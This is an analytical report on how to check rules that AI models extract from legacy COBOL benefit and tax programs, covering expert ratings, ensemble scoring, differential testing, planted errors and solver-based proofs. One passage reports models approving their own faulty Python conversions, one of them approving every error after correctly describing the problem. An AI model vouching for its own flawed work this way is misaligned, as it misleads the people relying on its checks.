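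Kalohia also counts errors across all the code, reporting 5,950 for the tool and 5,492 for people doing the same analysis by hand. The tool was about three times as fast, so its slightly higher count may be acceptable. But the paper doesn't define an error, and it divides the counts by lines of code, which gives rates below half a percent. Most lines contain no rule, so the share of wrong rules must be higher. The errors people made also mean that a list written by experts is an imperfect answer key.

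### How MITRE's automatic scores compared with expert ratings

If a computer could score each description, an agency could send back only the bad ones. Naik and Brunelle concluded in 2025 that the available measures did not match experts' judgments. This followed experiments their team at MITRE published in *Leveraging LLMs for Legacy Code Modernization* (Diggs, Doyle and colleagues, 2024). The experiments used two sets of code, only one of them from government. The government code was 5,107 lines from the Veterans Health Administration's patient-record system, written in MUMPS, a language from the 1960s. The other set was 13,344 lines of IBM assembly that Walmart had made public.

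The researchers replaced the programmers' comments with labelled placeholders and had GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Sonnet, Llama 3 and Mixtral fill them in. These models are long out of date, and they wrote comments on single lines, which is a smaller task than extracting rules. Four experts on MUMPS and five on assembly then rated samples of the new and original comments for truth, completeness, readability and usefulness.

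The models did well on MUMPS, with GPT-4 Turbo averaging 9.1 out of 10 for truth. Llama 3 averaged 6.5 on assembly, but the programmers' own comments scored only 7.3. The researchers then checked whether any automatic measure rose and fell with these ratings. A correlation of 1 would mean that the measure tracked the ratings perfectly, and 0 would mean that it was no guide to them.

| Automatic measure | Needs an existing comment? | Strongest correlation listed with any expert rating |
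|---|---|---|
| Complexity of the code, or cost of generating the comment | No | 0.25 |
| Reading level of the comment | No | 0.26 |
| Words or letter sequences shared with the programmer's comment | Yes | 0.27 |
| Similarity in meaning to the programmer's comment, as computed by another model | Yes | 0.34 |

The best correlation, 0.34, was with ratings of usefulness, and it accounts for only about 12 percent of the variation in those ratings (0.34 squared). Truth matters most in extracted rules, and the same measure's correlation with truth was 0.19 on MUMPS and 0.31 on assembly. The measure also needs an existing comment to compare with, which agencies often don't have.

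The assembly results are weaker evidence against the measures than they look, because the experts barely agreed with one another. Their ratings scored between 0.12 and 0.22 on a scale where 1 is complete consistency, and no formula can track ratings that inconsistent. The automatic measures also failed to track the experts' ratings on MUMPS, where consistency was higher, between 0.65 and 0.89.

MITRE's later work moved away from comparing texts. *Can LLMs Replace Humans During Code Chunking?* (Glasz, Escamilla and colleagues, 2025) found that comments were up to 20 percent more factual when a model rather than a person decided where to split the code. An agency that has experts rate a sample of descriptions should therefore have them rate a new sample if it changes how it splits the code.

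*Impact of Comments on LLM Comprehension of Legacy Code* (2025), also from MITRE, proposes multiple-choice questions as an objective measure of how well a model understands old code. MITRE's *IT Modernization Pipeline and Roundtrip Code Conversion*, an undated description of methods it offers for licensing, describes using such quizzes to find "hotspots", places in the code that are likely to cause translation errors. A second method has models identify and classify their own errors. MITRE does not report how many errors either method finds.

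A wrong answer on such a quiz is a good reason to look at that part of the code, but a right answer is less informative, because the models that Maharaj, Menon and colleagues tested on the outpatient pricer did far worse without answer choices.

### Comparing the answers of several models

Another model might be able to grade a description if no formula can. *Ensemble Methodology for Reference-Free Confidence Estimation in LLM-based Code Summarization*, by researchers at Infosys and two universities in Illinois, builds a score from the agreement between models. Infosys uses this approach when it works on customers' code.

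Three models summarise the same piece of COBOL: Infosys's own system, which runs on an OpenAI model, Meta's Llama 3.3 and xAI's Grok 3. Another OpenAI model acts as judge. It compares the Llama summary with the Infosys summary, and then the Grok summary with the Infosys summary. Each time it returns a verdict (agree, mostly agree or disagree) and a score s from 0 to 10. The support u from a comparison is s if the verdict is agree or mostly agree, and 0 if it is disagree. The agreement score is

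C = (u₁ + u₂) / 2 − penalty,

with anything below 0 raised to 0. The penalty applies only when both verdicts are disagree, and it grows as the two scores fall.

Suppose the judge gives the first comparison a 10 with "agree" and the second a 5 with "disagree". Then C = (10 + 0) / 2 = 5, which puts the summary in the middle range that people should review. The penalty, as defined, never changes a score, because when both verdicts are "disagree", u₁ and u₂ are both 0 and C is already at its minimum.

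The full method adds two more signals. The first, Q, is based on perplexity, which is high when a model gave low probability to the words it ended up writing. The second, V, is a rating of how much of the code the summary covers, which a model gives three times and the method averages. Both run up to 10, and the final score is

F = (αC + (1 − α)Q) × V / 10,

where α is between 0.6 and 0.8. With C = 5, Q = 9, V = 8 and α = 0.7, the bracket comes to 6.2 and F to about 5. Multiplying by V means that a summary with large gaps can't score well, however much the models agree about the rest.

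The researchers tested the method on CardDemo, a sample credit-card application that Amazon publishes. Experts with at least 15 years of mainframe experience wrote reference summaries and judged the generated ones.

| Final score | Summaries | Acceptable to the experts |
|---|---|---|
| 7 or more | 17 | 16 |
| 4 to under 7 | 10 | 6 |
| Under 4 | 3 | 0 |

The paper concludes that an organisation could use the top group without review. One bad summary in 17 is weak evidence for that, since the true rate could plausibly be as high as 29 percent. The text describes 100 pieces of code, but the results add up to 30. The formula also gives a score of about 0.7 for a summary with a perplexity of 7.8 and a coverage of 7, but the paper lists it at 5.5, which puts it in the middle group instead of the bottom one.

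The bigger problem is that the experiment did not test whether a rule is more likely to be right when several models agree on it. Only one model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote summaries, and the researchers scored them only on perplexity and coverage. The results are some evidence that those two signals help to sort summaries.

### How often different models make the same mistake

Agreement between two judges is more reliable than a single verdict if their errors are unrelated. If each judge errs with probability a, both err with probability a². With a = 0.1, both are wrong in 1 case in 100, while a single judge is wrong in 1 in 10. The Infosys method's penalty is based on this argument and assumes that the two comparisons are roughly independent. But the same model makes both comparisons, and both involve the same Infosys summary, so a construct that causes an error in one will tend to cause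 an error in the other.

The same calculation applies to the models that read the code. If their errors have a correlation of ρ, the probability that both are wrong is

a² + ρa(1 − a).

With a = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, this is 0.055, so two models would both be wrong on 550 rules in 10,000. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong on 100.

Nobody seems to have measured this correlation for rules extracted from COBOL. The nearest evidence is from *Articulate but Wrong* (Reddy, Lolla and Sanku, 2026), which tested 11 models on converting 60 short pieces of Python 2, an outdated version of the language, to Python 3. In 20 of them, a natural-looking conversion would silently change the result. For example, dividing 5 by 2 gives 2 in Python 2 but 2.5 in Python 3. The correlation between two models' failure rates across the 60 pieces averaged 0.52, and at least eight of the 11 models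 failed on a small core of the numerical pieces however the researchers worded the request. Some of this correlation arises because the researchers deliberately mixed easy and hard pieces. But real systems also contain both, and an agency most needs a second opinion on the hard parts.

Work in other fields also suggests that models often give the same wrong answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. An extracted rule can be wrong in many more ways than a multiple-choice answer, so the rate of matching errors in extraction is probably below 87 percent. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three companies' models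 had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

Using better models may not prevent shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models agreed on wrong answers more often when they came from the same company, shared an architecture, or were both more accurate. Using models from different companies, as the Infosys method does, should reduce shared errors but won't eliminate them.

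Disagreement between models is more useful than agreement, because if two models give contradictory versions of a rule, at least one is wrong and an analyst knows where to look. In the Colombian test, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of questions, so they could all have agreed on a wrong answer for at most 1.6 percent. An agency could therefore learn a lot by treating any disagreement as a warning, though it would have many warnings to check. This method would miss a condition that every model omits, such as "units greater than 0", because their summaries would still match.

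### Turning the rules back into code

In a round-trip check, one model writes rules from the old code, and a second model writes new code from the rules alone. If the new code matches the old, the rules presumably contained everything needed to rebuild it. If the rules omit the 800 limit, for instance, the second model is unlikely to include it, and comparing the new code with the old should show the gap. The method needs no reference documentation, and a reviewer can compare code with code instead of code with prose.

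Plain language seems to work well as the middle step of a round trip. *Specification-Based Code-Text-Code Reengineering for LLM-Mediated Software Evolution* (2026) compared it with pseudocode, graphs and compiler-style notation, and got the best results with plain language. That makes the round trip practical, but it doesn't show that one finds wrong rules. Naik and Brunelle include round-trip evaluation in a diagram of MITRE's process but give no results for it.

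The main objection is that the check tests how one model interprets rules written by another, and the second model can fill gaps from general knowledge. Given the rule "for fewer than 32 units, pay the flat amount", it may well add a test that the number of units is above zero, because careful programmers usually do. The new code then matches the old, but the rule still lacks that condition when someone else uses it to build the real system. With public programs such as the Medicare pricers, the second model may even reproduce the original code from its training data.

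The check can also fail when the rules are good. In *AgentModernize*, Ahmed and Galib (2026) had GPT-4o-mini, a small and now outdated model, extract rules from eight invented programs of 195 to 310 lines. A comparison by hand showed that the extracted rules covered 98 of the 106 rules on a reference list. But the code that the same model wrote from the extracted rules passed only 23 percent of the tests on average. Anyone who saw only the test results would have blamed the rules. Newer models write much better code, so false alarms should now be rarer.

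Ahmed and Galib's system also has its own checking step, which writes tests from the extracted rules and runs them on the new code. This can show that programmers have departed from the rules. It can't reveal an omission, because a rule that isn't on the list never gets a test. (The 23 percent comes from a separate set of tests, based on the reference list.)

Using one model for both directions adds the risk that it will misread the code and its own rules in the same way. Reddy and colleagues tested something close to this by asking each model whether its own conversion behaved like the original, without telling it whose work it was. Of the 262 cases where a conversion had silently changed the result, the models approved 83, or 32 percent. Six of the 11 models approved none of their own errors, and one approved all of its own. Because models differ this much, an agency should test a model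 on known errors before using it as a checker.

The model that approved everything sometimes explained the problem correctly before giving its approval. In one case it stated that Python 2 and Python 3 divide whole numbers differently, then concluded that nothing had changed because both versions used the same division sign. An agency that ran both versions with 5 and 2 would get 2 in Python 2 and 2.5 in Python 3.

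## How does differential testing compare extracted rules with the old program?

Differential testing extends the comparison used for the Python division to a whole set of rules. An agency gives the old program and the extracted rules the same inputs and investigates every difference in their outputs. The result depends heavily on which inputs the agency chooses.

### From written rules to a list of differences

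The extracted rules are in prose, so programmers first have to make them executable. The safest form is probably a table with one row per rule, giving its conditions and formula, plus a small program that applies the rows in order. Programmers who write ordinary code from the rules tend to fill gaps with common sense, and the test then checks their guesses as well as the rules. For the same reason, the small program should stop with an error if no row sets a payment, instead of paying zero.

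The tester runs the old program and the extracted rules with the same claim, stored record, rate tables and date, then compares every output field, including changes to the record and flags for later jobs. A wrong flag may have no effect on today's payment but reduce next month's.

Each difference then has to lead back to a rule. Suppose the rules for the invented benefits program lack the exception for survivors, and the tester runs these three cases:

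| Claim type | Base amount | Other pension | Old program pays | Extracted rules pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survivor | 900 | 150 | 800 | 650 |
| Survivor | 900 | 0 | 800 | 800 |
| Other | 900 | 150 | 650 | 650 |

The difference disappears if the claimant has no other pension or isn't a survivor. So the error must be in how the rules treat survivors' other pensions, and testers can trace it to the subtraction using a log of the rules that ran. In a real system, one wrong rule can cause thousands of differences, so testers usually need to group them before tracing them.

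The goal is no unexplained differences, which is a much stricter standard than a high pass rate. In Vals AI's migration test, GPT-6 Astra passed at least half of the hidden tests on 89 of 120 migrations between modern languages, but it did not fully reproduce any program. Only Claude Fable 5 did, and only for six, though faulty tests may explain some of the failures.

Researchers also use weaker measures than running both programs. *Enterprise Scale COBOL to Java Translation LLMs Augmented with Program Analysis*, about an IBM product, reports a median functional score above 75 percent, but a language model assigned the scores. Checking only whether the new code compiles is weaker still. Dau and colleagues report that 97.9 percent of COBOL-Coder's Java translations compiled, but 83.9 percent were correct.

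### Why the old program can supply the answers

Every test needs an oracle, a source of correct answers. A good oracle for tax software takes a lot of work to create. Lawyers at the French tax authority write its test cases by hand every year, according to *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* (2020), in which Merigoux, Monat and Protzenko describe rebuilding the country's income tax program without AI.

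The old program can be the oracle for extracted rules, because the rules are faithful if they give the same results as the program. Testers don't need a specification, and they don't have to work out what the law requires. They can also run the program to see what happens in cases that no document covers, such as when a claimant's other pension is larger than the benefit.

Ferenczi, Docherty and colleagues (2026) describe in *Agentic Method for Deterministic Validation of Legacy Code Migration* how American Express tests Java versions of its COBOL programs against the originals in this way. They note that checking whether the old program is correct would require a separate specification.

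### What random samples miss

Suppose that 1 in 10,000 hospice claims has a continuous home care line with zero units, and that the extracted rule pays the wrong amount on these claims. If a share p of all claims reveals an error, a random sample of n claims misses it with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.0001, the chances are:

| Random claims tested | Chance of missing the error |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% |
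| 10,000 | 37% |
| 30,000 | 5% |

If an error affects one in 10,000 claims, a tester needs about 30,000 randomly chosen claims (ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999) for a 95 percent chance of catching it. If the error occurs when a claim has zero units, the tester can find it by deliberately submitting one such claim.

The chance of catching every error falls when there are several rare ones. If ten unrelated errors each affect 1 claim in 10,000, a sample of 30,000 claims has about a 95 percent chance of catching any one of them, but only about a 60 percent chance of catching all ten (0.95¹⁰).

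When a sample shows no differences, testers can still estimate an upper limit on how common the remaining errors are. After 30,000 matching claims, a tester can be 95 percent confident that no more than about 1 in 10,000 similar claims would differ. For an agency that pays 10 million claims a year, that could still mean as many as about 1,000 wrong payments a year.

Some errors in tax software show up in very few test cases. Tizpaz-Niari, Darian and colleagues (2022), in *Metamorphic Testing and Debugging of Tax Preparation Software*, tested OpenTaxSolver, an open-source program for US income tax. In one test of itemized deductions, the 2020 version failed an average of 10 out of 36,235 cases. At that rate, a run of 1,000 random cases would find no failure about three times in four. Purely random cases might find failures even less often, because the search favored inputs close to earlier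 failures.

### Choosing cases from records and from code

The hospice rule shows how much the choice of test cases matters. The old program pays the flat amount if the units are greater than 0 and less than 32. Suppose one extracted version drops the first condition, and another misreads "less than 32" as "32 or less". Only a case with 0 or fewer units can expose the first error, and only a case with exactly 32 units can expose the second.

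| Source of test cases | Finds the dropped condition? | Finds the misread limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Past claims | Only if one has zero units | Only if one has exactly 32 |
| Boundary values from the old code | Yes | Yes |
| One case for each branch of the old code | Yes | Only if a case happens to have exactly 32 |
| Pairs of cases with a known relation | Only if someone states a relation for zero units | Only if someone states a relation for 32 |

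Past claims include some odd combinations of facts that testers wouldn't think to invent. They also come with the old program's recorded results, so a tester can sometimes use them without running the program. But unusual cases are rare among them, and past claims can't cover next year's rates.

Making small random changes to existing cases doesn't add much. Merigoux and colleagues produced 1,267 new cases this way from 476 usable ones written by the tax authority's lawyers. The new cases helped them work out how the tax program's old language behaved, but tested fewer of the program's calculations than the originals did.

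They had more success with a fuzzer, a tool that repeatedly changes inputs and keeps the changes that reach new code. It produced about 30,000 valid cases, which they reduced to 275. These reached calculations that the lawyers' cases had missed and exposed a few bugs in the new software.

Boundary values are the inputs on either side of each comparison in the code. For the hospice rule they are 0, 1, 31 and 32 units. A tester has to take them from the old code, because the extracted rule no longer contains the comparison with zero. The constants in the extracted rules also need tests, in case the model invented one. A program with 800 comparisons needs only a few thousand boundary cases, but each case must also meet the conditions for the program to reach that comparison.

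Symbolic execution can find inputs that meet those conditions. A tool treats the inputs as unknowns, follows one path through the program and collects the conditions on that path. For the hospice formula, these are code 0652, units above 0 and units below 32. A solver then finds values that satisfy them all, such as one unit. To take the other branch at a condition, the tool reverses that condition and solves again. Reversing "units above 0" produces the zero-unit claim.

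*Automated Testing of COBOL to Java Transformation* (Hans et al., 2025) uses this method to generate tests for COBOL and then runs them on the translated Java. The tests cover one unit at a time, so they can miss errors in how the units work together. Following every path through a whole program quickly becomes impossible, since 20 independent IFs in a row create more than a million paths.

COBOL's data formats make this harder, because a program can read the same bytes as a number in one place and as text in another. Iwama and Tateishi (2015), in *COBOL Symbolic Execution for Test Data Generation based on Bit-vector logic*, built a tool that tracks individual bytes, because byte-level differences between systems cause many migration problems. *Performance improvement of automated test input data generation by using value concretization*, from IBM, reports that tracking bytes slows the solver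 and that replacing some unknowns with actual values helps. *SEDCoT* (2026) notes that no open-source tool appears to do symbolic execution on COBOL directly. Its method first translates the COBOL into another language, and uses a language model to write test cases for paths the solver can't handle.

### Two tests of COBOL against Java at American Express

American Express has published two of the most detailed recent studies of differential testing. Both compare translated Java with the original COBOL rather than testing extracted rules, but a tester could use the same methods on rules.

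In the July 2026 study, Ferenczi and colleagues ran six search methods on each program to find inputs that reached new branches. All six stalled within two or three branches of one another. An AI agent then changed the COBOL and the Java in the same way to force both to run the code the searches had not reached.

On a 4,114-line program, this raised the number of paragraphs reached from 110 to 135 out of 142, and the final tests covered 91.9 percent of branches. The two versions agreed on all 166 runs. But the forced runs may put the program in a state that no real case can produce, so agreement on them is weaker evidence, and a difference might not matter.

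The October study, *Certifying Repeatable Entry-Replay Witnesses for COBOL-to-Java Migration* (Ferenczi, Bessonov and colleagues, 2026), avoids this by working backwards. AI agents look for values that trigger a branch, then trace back through the program's earlier paragraphs to find inputs that would produce those values. A case counts only if it reaches the branch from the start of the program and gives the same result when repeated.

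The program in this study has 33,429 lines, more than either Medicare pricer. The first 50 cases covered 47.8 percent of its branches, 400 covered 68.3 percent, and all 849 covered 78.1 percent. The comparisons exposed 61 faults in the Java version. After the repairs, the two versions agreed on all 849 cases. The final check took about 12 minutes, so an agency could repeat such a check after every change to its rules, though building the cases took weeks.

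### Testing pairs of cases with a known relation

A tester who can't run the old program may still know how two results should compare. In metamorphic testing, the tester changes one fact about a case and checks whether the result changes in the expected direction. For example, a blind taxpayer should never owe more than a sighted one whose return is otherwise identical.

Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues wrote 16 such relations with the help of tax experts and generated tens of thousands of cases for OpenTaxSolver. In 2020, married people who filed separately could not get the earned income tax credit, so claiming it should not have changed their refund. The 2020 version failed this test in 16,381 of 19,936 cases. It also failed all 18,258 cases involving couples who filed jointly and earned too much for the credit.

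These were missing eligibility conditions, the same type of error that AI models make when they drop a condition. The researchers also trained a decision tree, a simple model made of yes-or-no questions, to separate failed cases from passed ones. For instance, it showed that one failure occurred only when medical expenses exceeded a certain amount. Testers could group differences between an old program and its extracted rules in the same way.

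The relations come from the law, so they can also reveal faults in the old program. In the invented benefits program, a claimant with a larger other pension should never get a larger payment as a result. With a base amount of 300, a claimant whose other pension is 300 gets nothing, but one whose other pension is 450 gets 150 because of the missing minus sign. Faithful rules fail this test just as the old program does. If either the rules or the program fails a test that the other passes, the rules are not faithful.

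Testing a simple relation, such as whether tax rises with income, can also miss large errors. Gogani-Khiabani, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software*, give the example of a tax of 10 percent on the first $11,600 of income and 12 percent on the next part. Someone with an income of $20,000 owes $2,168. A faulty program that charges a flat 12 percent produces $2,400, but it still passes the test because the tax it calculates also rises with income.

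They therefore compare three incomes at a time. One of their examples uses $35,000, $40,525 and $48,000, where the rate rises from 12 to 22 percent at $40,525. The tax grows by 12 cents per extra dollar between the first two incomes, and by an average of 17.75 cents between the first and the third. A flat tax fails this test because the two rates are equal. But a program that puts the threshold at $41,000 passes, because its average of 17.4 cents is still above 12. Relations like these are unlikely to catch a wrong but plausible constant, such as the $1,300 limit that Claude Code reported in place of $1,288.

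### How a difference of one cent arises

The hospice formula multiplies $98.19 by the local wage index and adds $44.72. With an index of 0.8457, this gives

98.19 × 0.8457 + 44.72 = 127.759283.

COBOL usually stores money in fixed-point fields, which have a set number of digits before and after the decimal point. If the payment field has two decimal places, COBOL by default cuts off any extra digits, which would give $127.75. The hospice code contains the word ROUNDED, so the result is $127.76. If an extracted rule is only "multiply by the wage index and add 44.72", programmers have to guess whether to round or cut off the extra digits.

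They could also get a different result by rounding only at the end. If a program paid this amount for 30 days, rounding each day's payment would give $3,832.80, and rounding only the total would give $3,832.78.

If the extracted rules cut off the digits after the cent where the old program rounds, about half of all payments will be a cent short, assuming those digits are evenly spread. On 10 million payments, that would produce about five million differences in the test results and $50,000 in underpayments. A cent can decide whether someone passes an income limit, so it is risky to ignore differences of up to a cent, though testers may be tempted to when there are so many.

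Some test cases can't reveal this mistake. With a wage index of 1, the formula gives exactly $142.91, so there is nothing to round. A tester has to choose inputs that give a result whose third decimal is 5 or more.

Real rounding rules can be stranger than either of these. Merigoux and colleagues understood some of the French program's rules only after carefully studying the code the old system generated. When that system truncates a number, it adds 0.000001 and then rounds down to a whole number, so 2.9999995 becomes 3, although a reader would expect "truncate" to give 2.

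### Testing written statements with LegacyCodeBench

LegacyCodeBench, from January 2026, applies differential testing to documentation written by AI. A script, rather than a second model, searches the text for statements in certain forms, such as "X is calculated by multiplying Y by Z". It then chooses values for Y and Z, runs the original COBOL program with them and checks whether X comes out as stated.

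The benchmark contains 200 public COBOL programs. It combines three scores, each out of 100:

Total = 0.3 × coverage + 0.2 × writing quality + 0.5 × behavior.

Coverage measures how closely the wording matches a list of rules and data that a parser found in the code. Writing quality includes readability and valid references to lines of code. Behavior is mainly the share of statements that were true when the program ran. Documentation with no testable statements scores zero for behavior, so a model can't score well by being vague. A task's whole score drops to zero for certain serious errors, such as inventing an input field or getting at least half of the statements wrong.

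Nikita and Thiyagarajan report these results:

| Tool or model | Coverage | Writing quality | Behavior | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legacy Insights | 94 | 96 | 90 | 92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96 | 78 | 91 | 90 |
| AWS Transform | 98 | 68 | 91 | 88 |
| IBM Granite 13B | 93 | 72 | 90 | 87 |
| GPT-4o | 92 | 71 | 89 | 86 |

The table doesn't support their conclusion that specialized COBOL tools significantly outperform general models. Claude Sonnet 4, a general model, came second, and Legacy Insights leads only because of its writing, since the behavior scores are almost identical. Judging by these scores, roughly one statement in ten was wrong or failed its check, even for the best of these now outdated models.

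The behavior score covers only what the documentation states, so an omitted rule doesn't lower it. A dropped condition may not lower it either. If the documentation says "for fewer than 32 units, pay the flat amount" but leaves out the program's exception for zero units, a test with 10 units will pass and only a test with zero will fail. Nikita and Thiyagarajan give no details of how the benchmark picks its test values.

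The benchmark also does not execute database calls or calls to CICS, IBM's software for online transactions. It compares the documentation with 16 fixed patterns instead. These calls are typical of the 59 programs in the hardest group, so the programs most like a government system are tested least by execution. The good results on that group are therefore weak evidence that models can handle large systems.

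Its descriptions also conflict. The paper lists 50 programs in the easiest group and a maximum length of 5,000 lines, but Nikita and Thiyagarajan's web page for the project lists 80 programs and 3,000 lines.

### What makes old programs hard to test

*COBOL to Java and Newspapers Still Get Delivered* (De Marco, Iancu and Asinofsky, 2018) describes testing as "the most vexing area of work" in moving The New York Times's home-delivery system from COBOL to Java. That conversion used automatic translation without AI, and Iancu worked for a company that sells such conversions. Benefits systems have the same testing difficulties, often to a greater degree.

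Stored history complicates the comparison. A pension can depend on decades of earnings and on flags that earlier batch jobs set, so a test claim is useless without a matching record. Running one version may also change that record. Testers have to restore it before running the other version so that both start from the same data.

Many programs also read the computer's clock, so testers have to give both versions the same artificial date. They have to vary that date between tests because some rules apply only at the end of a year or when the agency recomputes an old claim.

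Few testers have a spare mainframe on which to run the old program. American Express used GnuCOBOL, an open-source compiler for ordinary computers, but programs compiled with it may behave differently than they do on a mainframe. For example, mainframes usually sort letters before digits, while ordinary computers sort digits first. A program that checks whether a code comes before "A" would therefore treat the code "7" differently on the two machines. If testers run both the old program and the extracted rules on ordinary computers, the results can match and still differ from what the agency pays. Running a few hundred of the same cases on the real mainframe would help reveal such differences.

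Tests that use simulated databases and files also leave some behavior unchecked. In the October study, Ferenczi and colleagues did not compare the contents of 36,362 records that the programs wrote to simulated files, or the request details in 44,993 calls to other systems. They also left out every run that ended in an error, and for a benefits agency those runs could include the claims that need the most care.

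Real records would fill some of these gaps, but they contain personal data. American Express used no customer data in either study. Agencies can disguise the records, but changing a date of birth may also change who qualifies. Static analysis can list the fields that no rule reads, which agencies can safely replace. Outside testers may not get the records at all. The French tax authority did not give Merigoux and colleagues its test cases for taxes adjusted after an audit, although special rules apply to those taxes.

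### Planting errors to measure a test set

A tester can find out how good a set of cases is by adding known errors to a copy of the new system and counting how many the cases catch. Ferenczi and colleagues planted 450 errors in their Java program, one at a time, with 45 of each of ten types. Their 849 cases caught 214, or 47.6 percent. These are the results for seven of the types:

| Planted error | Errors in code that a test reached | Caught |
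|---|---|---|
| Deleted write to a file | 43 | 43 |
| Deleted call to a paragraph | 40 | 40 |
| Reversed condition | 42 | 39 |
| Changed comparison operator | 43 | 22 |
| AND swapped with OR | 45 | 13 |
| Changed sign of a stored number | 37 | 6 |
| Changed precision or rounding | 35 | 0 |

The Java had matched the COBOL on all of these cases, yet they missed more than half of the planted errors. They caught missing steps very reliably but were much less reliable at catching conditions that were slightly wrong. None of the ten types of planted error removes a single condition, as Claude Code did with the hospice rule. The closest types are probably the changed operators and the swaps of AND and OR, and the cases caught only 35 of those 88 errors.

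The researchers examined 32 of the errors that the test cases missed. Six made no difference to the program's behavior, so no test could have caught them. Catching the other 26 required input values that none of the relevant test cases contained. The tests had already reached much of this code, so adding boundary values would probably have helped more than covering more branches.

An agency can plant errors in the extracted rules by deleting a condition, changing a constant, leaving out a rule or swapping the order of two rules. The test results then give a rough estimate of how many real errors remain. If the tests catch a share c of the planted errors and find f real ones, the rules contained about f / c real errors in total. For example, if the tests catch 48 of 100 planted errors and find 60 real ones, the rules probably contained about 125 real errors, so about 65 remain.

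This assumes that the real errors are as easy to find as the planted ones. Errors that have survived earlier checks are likely to be harder to find, so the true number may be higher. An agency should also calculate the catch rate separately for each type of error, because American Express's overall rate was nearly half, but its rate for rounding errors was zero.

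## When can agreement be proved instead of tested?

The 849 test cases that Ferenczi and colleagues built missed more than half of the planted errors. A proof covers every input, including those nobody thought to test. Agreement is often easy to prove for a single rule, but much harder for a whole program that reads files and calls other systems.

### How a solver looks for a difference

In equivalence checking, a tool turns both versions into logical formulas and asks a solver for an input on which their results differ. The usual choice is an SMT solver (short for satisfiability modulo theories), a program that works out whether a set of statements about numbers and yes-or-no facts can all be true together. With P for the old program, R for the extracted rules and X for the admissible inputs, the solver looks for

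an x in X with R(x) ≠ P(x).

If it finds one, the rules are not faithful, and x can be used as a test case. If it proves there is none, the rules are faithful on all of X. If it runs out of time, we still don't know whether the rules are faithful.

Take the hospice rule, which lost the condition "units above 0" when Claude Code extracted it. With u for the units, which can't be negative, the solver has to satisfy

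u ≥ 0 and (u > 0 and u < 32) ≠ (u < 32),

where ≠ means that one side is true and the other false. From 1 to 31 units both sides are true, and from 32 up both are false. That leaves u = 0, and the solver returns it. Random testing can easily miss such a claim, but it makes no difference to the solver how rare it is.

The solver's answer depends on what the tester puts into X. If an earlier check in the pricer rejects lines with zero units, the tester can add that check to the formula, and the solver will report no difference. If the field could hold a minus sign, −5 units would be another difference. If an analyst corrects the rule to "1 to 31 units", it is right for whole numbers, but the solver may return half a unit if the formula lets u be any number. The formula therefore needs the field definitions from the copybook as well as the conditions.

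*IRONPROOF* (Blain, 2026) gives an example with a simplified tax program. The COBOL applies a rate of 24 percent to incomes up to and including $191,950, and 32 percent above that. A Python translation uses "less than" instead of "less than or equal to". Tests with incomes of $30,000, $75,000 and $150,000 all pass. The solver Z3 returned an income of exactly $191,950, for which the COBOL computes a tax of $46,068 and the Python computes $61,424.

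### Following every path through a program

Testers use symbolic execution to find inputs that reach a particular branch. It can also support a proof if the tool follows every path. For each path, the tool produces the conditions for taking it and a formula for the result, and a solver can compare that formula with the one from the other version.

Concolic execution (the name combines "concrete" and "symbolic") runs the program on actual values and records the conditions they satisfy. Suppose a tool runs the hospice rule on 10 units and records "above 0" and "below 32". It then reverses the second condition, which gives 32 units for the next run, and reverses the first, which gives 0. These three runs cover every path through the rule.

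In *CUTECat*, Goutagny, Fromherz and Monat (2024) give two reasons for using concolic rather than purely symbolic execution on programs that apply the law. First, a purely symbolic tool may get stuck on an operation the solver can't handle, while a concolic tool continues with the actual value, although it may then miss some paths. Second, a concolic tool produces concrete cases that a lawyer can compare with the statute.

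Testing one case on every path doesn't prove that two versions agree, because their results can match by chance. For example, a wage index of 1 could hide a rounding error. The tool also has to follow the old program's paths, since the extracted rule no longer mentions zero.

### What makes a proof easy or hard

Solvers work well on conditions, addition and multiplication by a constant. They have more trouble multiplying two unknowns, such as a rate and a number of hours, and even more with floating-point numbers, which store most decimal fractions only approximately. The team that rebuilt the French income tax program found that KLEE, a symbolic execution tool, could barely handle floating-point numbers. COBOL's fixed-point fields usually avoid this problem, provided that the formulas include the fields' limits.

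Loops are manageable if the number of passes has a fixed maximum. If a claim has at most ten lines, a tool can write out the loop body ten times. A loop that runs to the end of a file has no such limit, so the proof needs an invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and after each pass. For a loop that adds up payments, the invariant could be "the total equals the sum of the lines read so far". No method can find a suitable invariant for every loop.

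Files, databases and calls to other programs cause a different problem, because the tool needs a formula for whatever they return. If it allows any value at all, the solver will report differences that can't happen in practice. If it leaves the value out, the proof is incomplete. Even dates are hard to handle, since adding a month to January 31 has no obvious answer. The tool that Goutagny and colleagues built only partly supports dates and lists.

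The best way to limit these difficulties is to prove one rule at a time. The old program applies steps p₁ to pₙ in order, and the extracted version applies rules r₁ to rₙ. If each rᵢ changes every possible record exactly as pᵢ does, then R = P, and no solver has to analyze the whole program. If one rule changes, the agency needs only one new proof. But this works only if both lists have the same steps in the same order. The agency still has to check the rules against a full list of the program's branches, because the proofs don't cover rules that were never extracted.

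### What French researchers proved and what they tested

Before anyone can prove something about an old program, someone has to write down exactly what each statement in its language does. For the French income tax, this took more than a year. The program has 92,000 lines of M, a language the tax authority designed in 1990, and 35,000 lines of unpublished C. According to *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code*, the researchers first typed test cases into the authority's online simulator. Later they could read the old compiler's source code, but only at the authority's offices and without taking any of it away.

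They needed to see it because M treats a blank box on a tax form as undefined, not zero. Adding 0 to a blank gives 0, but multiplying it by 0 leaves it undefined. In a simplified example from the paper, households with more than two children get a larger tax break and all others get a minimum one. The condition is "number of children + 0 > 2". Without the "+ 0", a household that left the box blank would get an undefined amount instead of the minimum. But the "+ 0" looks useless, so any person or AI extracting the rules would be tempted to drop it.

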